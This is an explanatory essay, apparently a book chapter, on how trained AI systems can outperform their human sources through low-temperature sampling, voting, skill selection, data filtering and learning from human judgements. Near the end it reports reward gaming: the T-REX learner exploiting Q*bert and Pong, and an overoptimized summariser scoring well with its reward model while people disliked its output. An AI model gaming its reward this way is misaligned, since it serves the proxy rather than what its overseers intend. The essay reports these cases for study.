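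The improvement came mainly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the weakest-trained model had played at a temperature of 0.001. For each move, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at *T* = 1 and used Stockfish to estimate how each choice affected the chance of winning. The low temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model played the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time at the low temperature, compared with 23% at *T* = 1.

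This fits the way weak players tend to lose. Someone may play sensibly for thirty moves and then give away her queen. Most other players would have kept the queen in that position, even though they blunder in others, so the most popular move avoids nearly all of these blunders.

Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise, and that they have not shown any new kind of abstract reasoning. The comparison is also with fairly weak players, since a rating of 1500 is more than 600 points below the strongest version of Stockfish in the test.

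The researchers also gave language models of various sizes questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models answered better at lower temperatures. This shows that the method is useful outside chess. It does not show that the models surpassed the people whose writing they had learned from, because the experiment did not compare the two.

### A hundred people who are usually wrong

In a simulation, the experimenter can make sure that errors are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the structure of a database of real facts and replaced all the names with invented ones, so that no model could know the answers in advance. They then created simulated experts, each of whom knew a given share of the facts and had a false belief about each of the others. The false beliefs were of the right type, so an expert who was wrong about a country would name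 another country.

The experts wrote ten million short paragraphs, in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y", and Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on them. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the test sentences correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At *T* = 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as expected from Proposition 1.

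The experts were wrong four times out of five, but they were wrong in different ways. For a typical fact, about twenty of them gave the true answer, while the other eighty gave many different false ones. With only a few experts, the true answer may be no more common than a false one. More paragraphs by the same experts would not help, because each expert repeats the same false beliefs throughout.

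This demonstrates the mechanism cleanly but doesn't show how often it works on real text. Abreu and colleagues themselves point out that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it.

### Mistakes that people share

People can make the same mistake without talking to each other. Two jurors may have heard the same lying witness, and two doctors may have learned from the same outdated textbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats this as the main weakness of Condorcet's theorem and describes a more realistic version, in which the facts available to everyone usually point to the truth but sometimes mislead. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at a limit below 100%. That limit is the probability that the shared facts point the right way, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

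Suppose four questions in five are straightforward, and each person answers them correctly 70% of the time. The fifth is misleading, and each person gets it right only 20% of the time. Each person is then right 60% of the time overall, as in the first example. A vote among three people is right 64.8% of the time, the same as before, and a vote among eleven is right 74% of the time, close to the 75.3% for independent errors. But a vote among 101 people is right only 80% of the time, compared with 98% for independent errors, and a larger group would do no better. The errors of a small group can therefore look independent when they are not.

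*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which deals with AI systems in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how much a vote loses in this way. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters, *N* voters count as

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6, and no number of votes can count as more than 3.3.

*Odds Law* (2026) explains that this formula measures how much the share of correct votes varies from one question to the next, not how accurate the majority is. In the example with misleading questions, ρ is one sixth, so 101 people count as fewer than six independent voters. Yet their majority is right 80% of the time, while a majority of seven independent voters would be right only 71% of the time. *Odds Law* also proves that if shared influences never make the voters more often wrong than right, a large enough group still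 reaches the truth, but more slowly. Questions that most people get wrong are what stop a vote from improving.

### Votes among language models

Developers often have a language model attempt the same question several times and take its most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), doing this with 40 attempts per problem raised the score of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school maths problems.

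Voting on finished answers can give a different result from setting a low temperature, because a model chooses one token at a time. For example, a model might start a problem with method A 40% of the time and always get it wrong, and start with methods B and C 30% of the time each and always get it right. At a temperature near zero, it always chooses method A and fails. A vote over many attempts at *T* = 1 gives the right answer, because methods B and C lead to the same answer and together receive about 60% of the votes.

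Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this affects how well such votes work. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with the reasoning switched on and off, so that nothing else about the model changed. Each version attempted every problem in five benchmarks eight times. For a problem with *n* wrong attempts, of which *n*ₐ gave the particular answer *a*, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong attempts match:

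*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1))

If four of six wrong attempts give 12 and the other two give 15, *C* is 14/30, or 0.47. If all six differ, *C* is zero. Reasoning raised the average *C* in all ten comparisons, which means that a reasoning model's wrong answers are more likely to match one another. On one set of maths problems, for example, the larger model's average rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

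Voting raised accuracy less for reasoning models on those maths problems, but they also had fewer errors to correct. It removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned. Reasoning made the wrong answers more alike, which might be expected to make voting less effective, but it also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right from 37% to 14% on average. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident. After correction for the number of tests, none beat a simple majority anywhere.

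*Model Capability Dominates* rejects another remedy, which is to tell the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, such as starting with small cases on one and working backwards on another. The paper calls this idea intuitive but wrong, and concludes that the model's ability matters more.

Using different models also helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so about 60% of the time. On the other, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both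 got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors. Still, a developer can't assume that different models make independent errors.

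*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and similarly concludes that, in its model of committees of such models, correlated errors leave some risk of a wrong decision however large the committee is. It adds that a simple majority may not be the best rule when one kind of mistake is worse than another. For example, if approving faulty software is worse than rejecting good software, a committee may do better to require more than a simple majority, and the right threshold depends on how correlated the errors are.

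In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If their errors had been independent, fifteen models that were each right only 75% of the time would have had a majority that was right about 98% of the time. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes could not show which model that was.

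## Combining what different people know

A majority vote fails on questions that most people get wrong, even when someone in the group has the right answer. Friends with a legal problem usually ask the one who is a lawyer instead of voting. A model that only predicts text can do something similar, because people tend to write more about what they know. Tax specialists produce much of the text about tax law, so a model that imitates that text mostly imitates tax specialists. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection.

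### When experts write most of the text

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each is right 70% of the time. Now suppose the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text that a model learned from, and the doctor wrote 90% of the medical text. If the model imitates that text exactly, it answers like the expert 90% of the time and like the other person 10% of the time on either subject. It is then right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time, more often than either person. If each had written only 10% of the text on their own subject, the model would be right 54% of the time, less often than either.

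This works even at *T* = 1. It doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which assumes that all sources are equally likely to answer each question. If the lawyer and the doctor had each written half of the text on both subjects, the imitator would be back at 70%.

Theorem 2.1 in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* gives a condition that must hold if an exact imitator of two sources, *a* and *b*, is to beat both. Let *r*ₓ(*a*) be *a*'s average score on question *x*, and let *g*(*a*|*x*) be the probability that *a* wrote the answer when *x* came up in training. The condition is

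E[(*r*ₓ(*a*) − *r*ₓ(*b*)) × (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0

where E means the average over the test questions. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes more about it. When the experts write 90% of the text on their own subjects, the lawyer's lead on legal questions is 0.4 in score and 0.8 in share of the text, and the product is 0.32. On medical questions both differences are negative, so the product is 0.32 again. When the experts write only 10%, it is −0.32.

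The proof starts from the fact that the imitator differs from *a* only when it answers like *b*. It therefore beats *a* only if answering like *b* helps on balance, which means E[*g*(*b*|*x*)(*r*ₓ(*b*) − *r*ₓ(*a*))] > 0. Beating *b* requires the same inequality with *a* and *b* swapped. Adding the two inequalities gives the condition.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a consultant who is right 90% of the time on everything wrote 90% of a body of text, and a student who is right 50% of the time on everything wrote the rest. The average is 0.32, as before, but the imitator scores 86%, below the consultant's 90%, because the student is not better than the consultant at anything. For the imitator to outscore both sources, each has to be better than the other at something.

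Selection can also correct a shared mistake, which voting cannot. Suppose nine people in ten believe a legal myth and the tenth is a lawyer who knows better. A poll would favor the myth nine to one. But if the lawyer has written about it twenty times and the others once each, 20 of the 29 passages are right, and at a low temperature the model will nearly always give the correct answer. This works only if the people who are wrong write less in total than the experts. On diets, for example, they may write more.

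Abreu and colleagues tested selection with the same kind of invented facts as in their voting experiment. They split the facts into 5,000 clusters, which stand for subjects, and varied each simulated expert's accuracy from cluster to cluster. Every expert knew 1% of all the facts in some runs and 10% in others. A setting α controlled how closely the experts kept to the subjects they knew: an expert with accuracy *s* in a cluster wrote down each of its facts with probability α*s* + (1 − α). Experts who know nothing about a subject never write about it at α = 1, but at α = 0.8 they write down a fifth of its facts and get them all wrong.

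The model trained on a million paragraphs, ten times each. With enough experts, it completed nearly all the test sentences correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, and its accuracy rose with α. But the experts' false beliefs seem to have been as scattered as in the voting experiment, so voting may explain part of the result. Giving all the uninformed experts the same wrong answer would better separate the effect of selection from that of voting.

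### Filtering for quality

Developers can choose which of the available sources to train on. The three sources wrote "Canberra" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so an exact imitator of all three writes it with probability 0.6. Dropping the worst source raises that to 0.75, and keeping only the best raises it to 0.9, the most that choosing among people can achieve.

Choosing among passages can. Suppose a share *p* of the passages is right, and a filter keeps each right passage with probability *t* and each wrong one with probability *u*. The share of right passages afterwards is

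*pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*u*)

If *p* is 0.6, a filter that keeps 80% of the right passages and 20% of the wrong ones leaves a collection that is 86% right. A filter that keeps 90% and 10% leaves a collection that is 93% right, and a model that imitates that collection exactly will beat the best source. The improvement comes from the filter, so whoever built it needed a way to tell good passages from bad, by their own idea of good.

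A developer can label every passage with an estimate of its quality, instead of deleting the poor ones, and later prompt the model with the "good" label. A model that imitates its data exactly would then reproduce the frequencies found among the good passages, as it would if the poor ones had been deleted. But it also learns from the poor passages, which may contain facts or vocabulary that the good ones lack. For chess games, the label could be the player's rating. Prompting for a rating higher than any in the data is riskier, because the model has no examples of how such a player plays.

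Filtering can also make a model less accurate. If a developer had kept only the best expert's paragraphs in the voting experiment, the model would have answered correctly about 20% of the time instead of more than 80%.

Often nobody has recorded who is skilled. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a method for this case and apply it to demonstrations of control tasks. They assume that each demonstrator acts well for some unknown fraction of the time, which differs between people, and badly otherwise. The method trains a classifier to predict who performed each action. Suppose Ines acts well 90% of the time, Paul does so 10% of the time, and each supplies half of the data. Then there is a 90% chance that a good action came from Ines, and the same chance that a bad one came from Paul. A classifier that has learned to recognise Ines's actions has therefore learned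 a good deal about which actions are good. The method alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating each person's skill. It works only if people differ in skill, because if Ines and Paul were equally skilled, knowing who performed an action would not help to judge its quality.

Even then, the recordings alone cannot show which group of actions is good. If Ines were the bad driver and Paul the good one, the classifier would find the same two groups. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert about a few examples, and they say one can be enough. The learner then practises the task, with the estimated quality of each action as its reward.

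In one set of tests the demonstrators acted well between 10% and 90% of the time, and in another between 5% and 15%. In both, the method outperformed the existing methods that Pan and colleagues compared it with, and did about as well as methods that learned from the good demonstrations alone. It therefore did much better than the average demonstrator, especially in the second set. However, the practice stage goes beyond imitation, so sorting the data may not fully explain these results. The method also assumes that everyone shares the same good and bad behaviour and differs only in how often they show each, whereas real drivers have bad habits of their own.

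### Joining facts that different people know

Selection can at most give each question to the person who answers it best. In the example of the lawyer and the doctor, an exact imitator could not get above 90%, however the text was divided. A group's writings can also contain the information needed to work out an answer that none of its members has.

The standard human example is the information scientist Don Swanson's 1986 paper, *Fish oil, Raynaud's syndrome, and undiscovered public knowledge*. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Some medical papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. Papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood less thick and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson read both and suggested that fish oil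 might help patients with Raynaud's. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in patients with the primary form of the condition, but not in those whose symptoms came from another disease. People who build hypothesis-generating software still cite Swanson's paper, as *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) does.

Joining two facts gave Swanson only a hypothesis to test, since fish oil might thin the blood without helping patients' fingers. Other combinations lead to a certain conclusion. If Y is the capital of X and Z is the mayor of Y, then Z is the mayor of the capital of X. Experiments on language models mostly use the second kind, because the answers are easy to mark.

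One reason to expect a model to learn to join facts is that this is much simpler than memorising every combination. Suppose there are a thousand people and places, with ten facts about each, and every fact leads to another person or place. That makes 10,000 single facts but 100,000 two-step ones. Instead of memorising the two-step facts in its training data, a model could learn to look up one fact and then another, which also works for combinations that never appeared in training.

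Abreu and colleagues tested this with experts who each knew one cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-step sentences that showed it the format. One expert knew both steps in each of those sentences. The test questions joined facts from different clusters, so no expert could have answered them.

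The model answered 34% of these correctly. Shortcuts, such as giving the answer that most often went with the second relation, would have scored 20%. When the model answered wrongly, it had usually learned both of the facts it needed, since it had learned nearly all of the single facts. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step sentences in training. Rewording the paragraphs of single facts in various ways raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-step sentences made no difference. In preliminary trials, larger models did little better.

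Writing out the intermediate step helped much more. The model got over 60% of the questions right when it first named the capital and then its mayor. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into selection, because some expert has written about each step. For models that reason in writing anyway, difficulty combining facts without writing out the steps may matter less in practice than one would expect from the 34% figure.

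The test was also easier than Swanson's task in one respect, because its questions specified which facts to combine, whereas nobody had asked Swanson about fish oil. Ten thousand medical findings make about fifty million pairs, nearly all of them useless, so a system that can combine any two facts on request still needs a way to decide which pairs are worth combining.

### Right answers that no source wrote

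More recently, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) asked models for facts that were missing from their training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* begins with an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the butterflies you have caught are the only ones of their species in your net, the chance that the next will be a new species is roughly one in five. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once estimates how much of the truth the training data leaves out. Kalai and Vempala had earlier used this share, μ, to show that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes state falsehoods, because it gives some probability to statements it has never seen.

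Uzunoglu and colleagues add that unseen statements are not all equally unlikely. Chemistry makes some untried formulas far more plausible than others. Suppose each plausible candidate has a chance of being true between *q*₁ and *q*₂, and a share λ of the model's unseen statements is not even plausible. If the model is well calibrated and the sample is large, the expected share *D* of its statements that are correct discoveries satisfies

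*q*₁(1 − λ)μ ≤ *D* ≤ *q*₂μ

With μ at 30%, λ at one half, and candidates that have a 10% to 20% chance of being true, discoveries would make up 1.5% to 6% of the model's output. For each discovery, the model would also produce four to nine plausible falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the real values of *q*₁ and *q*₂ in most sciences, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

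The researchers tested this direction by training two open models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, on a database of materials as it stood in November 2024. Each test question gave a material's chemical elements, desired properties and crystal structure, and the model had to supply the exact formula. The correct answers were added to the database after the models' training data ended, and no later than September 2025. In a second task, the models had to propose a single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity in three types of human cell.

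Both models found more of the missing answers as the share of examples with a one-off combination of elements, or an unusual DNA sequence, rose from zero to 100%. Giving one model more time to reason raised its scores without changing this pattern. The effect persisted when every training set covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements, so variety alone doesn't explain it. It disappeared when the model made three or five passes over its final set of examples. False statements, where Uzunoglu and colleagues counted them, also became more common as the share rose.

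These models gave correct answers that were not in their training data, so they did more than repeat their sources. The results are less impressive as science, because a new formula is not in itself an explanation. The question also named the elements, so the model mainly had to work out their proportions, and chemists may already know a formula that is missing from a database.

### Can a model propose a new cause?

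Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models cannot make the kind of leap that produces new explanations. The title refers to a diagram Einstein drew in a letter, in which a thinker jumps from experience to a set of axioms and then deduces their consequences. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when someone who knows that metal expands in heat concludes that a rail will expand. Induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes a cause for something surprising, as when an engineer sees a buckled rail and suspects the heat.

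Zahavy's test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it, Newton's theory fitted every known measurement except a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system rewarded for fitting data would have found almost no error to reduce, and would have been more likely to add a planet than to revise its theory of space and time. Deduction couldn't have supplied the new axioms either, because it has to start from axioms. In his account, Einstein reached the theory by imagining the physical sensations of someone falling, or of someone in a lift accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects would seem to fall as they do on Earth. Language models have no such sensations to draw on, so Zahavy thinks they would need to be able to act in realistic simulated worlds.

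He concedes that a current model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the theory and might have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so the mathematical discoveries that AI systems made later in 2026 do not refute it.

The argument is that models can't make such a leap because they lack a body. Most replies dispute the reason. Farmer's *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues that some discoveries consist in recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, and that a good diagram or notation can reveal this without any physical experience. The idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent may itself be such a discovery. Farmer doesn't claim that current models have general scientific creativity, and instead proposes a program of tests.

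Balani and Panda (2026) report another reply in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route from quantum theory. But Feynman knew what result he was aiming for, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1915. Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed units. He was responding to a problem in the mathematics of radiation, and no bodily sensation seems to have been involved.

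They nonetheless agree with Zahavy that models can't jump. Their historical example is Planck's work on heat radiation. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy, and they argue that an error must have physical consequences for a thinker before the thinker will abandon a basic rule. A trained model's weights don't change as it answers, so its errors have no such consequences for it. They cite experiments in which models stayed about as certain of their answers while their accuracy fell from 100% to 17% on harder causal questions. The historical argument seems weak, because Einstein, by Zahavy's account, faced almost no error. Planck also had more data than they acknowledge. He first found a formula that fitted new measurements of the radiation, then introduced discrete units of energy two months later to explain why it worked.

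*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, gives a different argument for the first claim. They say that when a model appears to infer a cause, it is giving the typical cause of a typical effect in its training data. That would explain why models often diagnose common illnesses correctly, and it would also mean that they will fail when the typical answer is wrong.

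Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested something close to that prediction. In a simple version of their puzzle, a hidden box lies between two visible ones, which hold one item each. An operation on the hidden box restores everything if done twice and never moves the item linked to the visible boxes. The natural answer is that the hidden box holds one item and the operation does nothing. The tester then adds that the operation must move something and that the box holds at most three items. Two items are too few, because the linked item must stay put and the other has nothing to swap with. The box must therefore hold three items, and the operation must swap the two that aren't linked.

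Shi and colleagues first checked that models gave the natural answer when nothing ruled it out. On the main set of puzzles, three commercial models did so in 106 of 108 trials. When the extra rules excluded that answer, the same three models found the unusual solution in 159 of 162 trials. The fourteen models in the study together gave the excluded answer only once in 13,300 attempts. So models can abandon a typical answer and construct an unusual one, at least when someone tells them what is wrong with the typical one. The study did not test whether models can work out for themselves what a new answer should satisfy, as Einstein had to do for a new theory.

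Zahavy's objection also sets a very high standard. Hardly any physicists have come up with a new theory of gravity, so a model that can't do that may still be better than nearly all of them at the rest of physics.

The obvious test is to train a model on old text and see what it discovers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with nothing later than 1911 in its training data could find general relativity by itself. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the makers of a model trained only on text from before 1931, who repeat that question. So far such models are too weak for the answer to mean much. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that GPT-1900, whose training text ends in 1900, scored 36.7% on an easy set of school science questions and 23.9% on a harder set, where guessing among four options would get about 25%. A model at that level would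 fail Hassabis's test whether or not Zahavy is right. A stronger one might pass because later text had slipped into its training data, which the paper says its main check on cutoff dates cannot rule out.

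## Learning from people's judgements instead of their work

People can often recognise better work than they can produce. A diner who can't cook, for example, can tell which of two soups is better. Developers can use this ability by letting a system do the work and asking people only to judge it. The first premise, that training rewards a system for matching what people produce, is false in this case.

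Cunningham attributes much of the gap between judging and producing to tacit knowledge, which people use when they judge something but can't consciously consult. He compares it to memory, where people recognise a word they have seen more easily than they recall it. Suppose a guide can give the right height for any spot on a ridge that someone names, but has the wrong mental picture of the whole ridge. If someone asks her for the highest point, she relies on that picture and names the wrong spot. A computer that had learned her answers about individual spots could compare them all to find the peak. Cunningham sees something similar in image generators. Programs are about as good as an average person at recognising what is in a picture, but far better than an average person at making one.

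Judging also helps because a judge can choose among many attempts. If a writer produces a good summary one time in ten, someone who can recognise a good summary will find at least one among 20 attempts 88% of the time. A language model can write 20 attempts in seconds.

### Fitting a model of the raters

The usual way to train a language model on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first compare pairs of the model's answers, which avoids the problem that one rater's six out of ten may be another's eight.

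The developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r̂*(*x*, *y*), which is an estimate of the raters' quality measure. The scores have to fit this formula:

probability that a rater prefers *y* to *y*′ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r̂*(*x*, *y*) − *r̂*(*x*, *y*′))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice the raters made. Next-token prediction uses the same kind of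 penalty.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score well. Usually it has to maximise

average score − *c* × KL(new model, original model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the original. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the new model makes each answer than the original did. The developer chooses *c*. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from answers that raters compared, and its scores may be meaningless for very different ones.

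The reward model learns to imitate the raters' choices, but the language model does not. Suppose raters pick the better of two answers only 60% of the time, and their errors are random. The reward model will learn to score the better answer about 0.4 points higher, and a language model that simply maximises the score will then give the better answer every time. As with low-temperature sampling, this removes random errors but not shared ones. If 60% of raters prefer the worse answer, the language model will always give that one.

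### Summaries of Reddit posts

The first clear case of a language model outdoing its human sources in this way came from OpenAI. People who write long posts on Reddit often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) trained some models only to imitate these summaries. It trained others further to score well on a reward model, which was fitted to people's choices between pairs of summaries.

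Raters then compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. A model as good as the posters would win 50% of these comparisons. A large model trained to imitate the posters won 43%, and a model about a tenth of its size, trained on people's judgements, won 61%. The large model was therefore slightly worse than the people it imitated, as one might expect of imperfect imitation, while the smaller model was better than them.

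Some of the advantage came from length, because a longer summary can include more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this and found that raters still preferred the summaries from a larger feedback-trained model about 65% of the time.

Cunningham objects that the comparison may be unfair. The raters had explicit instructions about what made a summary good, but as far as he could tell, nobody had given the writers those instructions or a reason to follow them. Someone summarizing her own post may want to be funny or to get people to read the whole thing. A commentary on the same work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, adds that the posters' summaries vary in quality, so beating them does not make a model superhuman. Careful human summaries written to the raters' instructions would have settled the matter, but Stiennon and colleagues did not collect them.

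Although all the feedback had concerned Reddit posts, the training carried over to news articles. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that raters also scored the larger model's news summaries above the human-written ones when length was taken into account. But the journalists, like the Reddit users, hadn't written for these raters. The experiments show that, by the raters' standard, a model can beat the people whose summaries it first imitated, but not that it could beat a skilled writer who was trying to meet that standard.

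### Inferring a goal from poor attempts

A system can also learn from judgements what people were trying to do, even when they did it badly. A child who watches three bad attempts to ride a bicycle, and hears which was best and which was worst, may work out that the aim is to go a long way without falling. The child can then try to go further than any of those attempts.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. It fits a reward model to demonstrations ranked from worst to best, using the Bradley-Terry formula, where the score of a demonstration is the sum of the scores of its moments. A learner then practises the task by trial and error, guided by the reward model. T-REX infers a goal that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, whereas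 earlier methods inferred one that made the demonstrations seem nearly perfect, so their learners had little to gain from doing better.

Brown and colleagues tested it on eight Atari video games. For each game they used 12 demonstrations from a partly trained program, ranked by their true scores. They hid the score on the screen, so the reward model had to judge from the rest of the picture. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and in four of them it more than doubled the score. These are the results for four of the games:

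| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The Q*bert result is less impressive than it looks, because the reward model predicted scores poorly in that game and the learner had found a way to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the reward model came to reward long games more than winning ones. So a learner can beat its demonstrators without having learned their goal. In Hero, the learner failed completely.

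Brown and colleagues also used games played by human novices. Given the true ranking of those games, T-REX clearly beat the best of them in three of five cases. In another test, people watched videos of the program's demonstrations and picked the better of two between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX learned from these unreliable judgements and still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, which fits the argument that random errors by raters matter less than one might think.

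The practice is essential because a T-REX learner has no examples of play better than the best demonstration. To find better play, it has to try things and see how they score.

### People whose tools hold them back

A person may also demonstrate a task badly because of the equipment. Someone who moves a robot arm with a joystick may have to switch modes to change direction, so the arm goes sideways, stops, and then goes down. A robot that imitates this person learns to stop and start in the same way, even though it could move diagonally.

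Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, avoid this by having the robot learn from the positions the demonstrator reached and ignore how she moved. Their program scores each position in a demonstration by how near it is to the goal. If the goal scores 1 and the score falls by 10% with each step away from it, a position two steps away scores 0.81. The robot then practises, and earns a reward whenever it moves to a position with a higher score.

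Positions that no demonstrator visited are harder to score. When the robot passes through them on its way between two positions the program can score confidently, the program spaces their scores evenly between those two. If the robot starts ten steps from the goal by the demonstrator's count and is two steps away after only four moves, the program scores the three positions in between as eight, six and four steps away. Shortcuts therefore get good scores. In a simple test on a grid, the robot learned to move diagonally, although the demonstrator could move only along rows and columns.

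A system that imitated the joystick user took 100 seconds to pick up an object with a real robot arm, and the new method took 12. That is about eight times as fast, although Li and colleagues describe it as ten times. The method works only for tasks with a clear end point, and the person it beat was using a joystick. Someone using their own hands would presumably have taken a second or two.

Some tasks are too hard to demonstrate with the available controls. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) asked operators to control a two-armed robot with virtual-reality equipment. The operators tried to make it carry a plate of small tomatoes, pass a marker from one hand to the other and stand it upright, and pour wine into a glass. In ten attempts at each task, they succeeded once with the marker and never with the others. Song and colleagues point out that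 the operators can still say immediately what went wrong, for instance that the plate tilted too far.

Their system, GLIDE, turns knowledge of this kind into software rules that change a command before the robot carries it out. A rule might keep both grippers at the same height while they hold the plate. An AI program writes the first rules from a description of the task and the control software, then revises them after watching recordings of people operating the robot with them. In one round, the robot stood the marker upright in nine of ten attempts but knocked it over as the gripper let go. The program then added a rule that held the gripper in place while it opened. The operators could then give useful demonstrations, from which the robot learned to do the tasks without an operator, though the rules stayed switched on.

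| Success in ten attempts | Tomatoes | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Operator with rules written by an expert | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Operator with GLIDE's final rules | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Trained robot with GLIDE's final rules | 70% | 60% | 60% |

With only ten attempts in each cell, the smaller differences could easily be luck. The robot clearly did better than the unaided operators, but not better than the same operators with the rules. GLIDE is also limited evidence about human judgement, because Song and colleagues did not measure how well operators could explain their failures. The system didn't rely on their explanations, since the AI program made its own diagnoses.

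### The ceiling moves to the raters

In all these cases, a system did better than the people or programs that showed it what to do, but it still depended on someone or something to distinguish better from worse. If no rater can see the difference between a sound proof and one with a subtle gap, the reward model can't learn it from their comparisons. If raters see a difference but prefer the worse answer, training makes the system worse. The system is then limited by how well people can judge answers, rather than how well they can write them. Silver and Sutton describe this limit, which AlphaGo's 37th move exceeded.

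The limit on a model's quality is usually higher when it learns from raters' judgements than when it learns from writers' work, but that limit is less stable because training rewards whatever earns approval. This can go wrong if the reward model's scores don't match the raters' judgements, or if those judgements are wrong.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the first problem. Having people judge every model in such an experiment would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the raters. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to its verdicts and optimised against those. The large model's score for the answers rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the true score followed

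gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gain reaches its peak of about 1.4 at *d* = 2.7. By *d* = 7.4 it is gone, and any further training leaves the system worse than when it started. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same thing with real people. When they optimised their summariser too hard, it wrote summaries that the reward model scored highly and people disliked.

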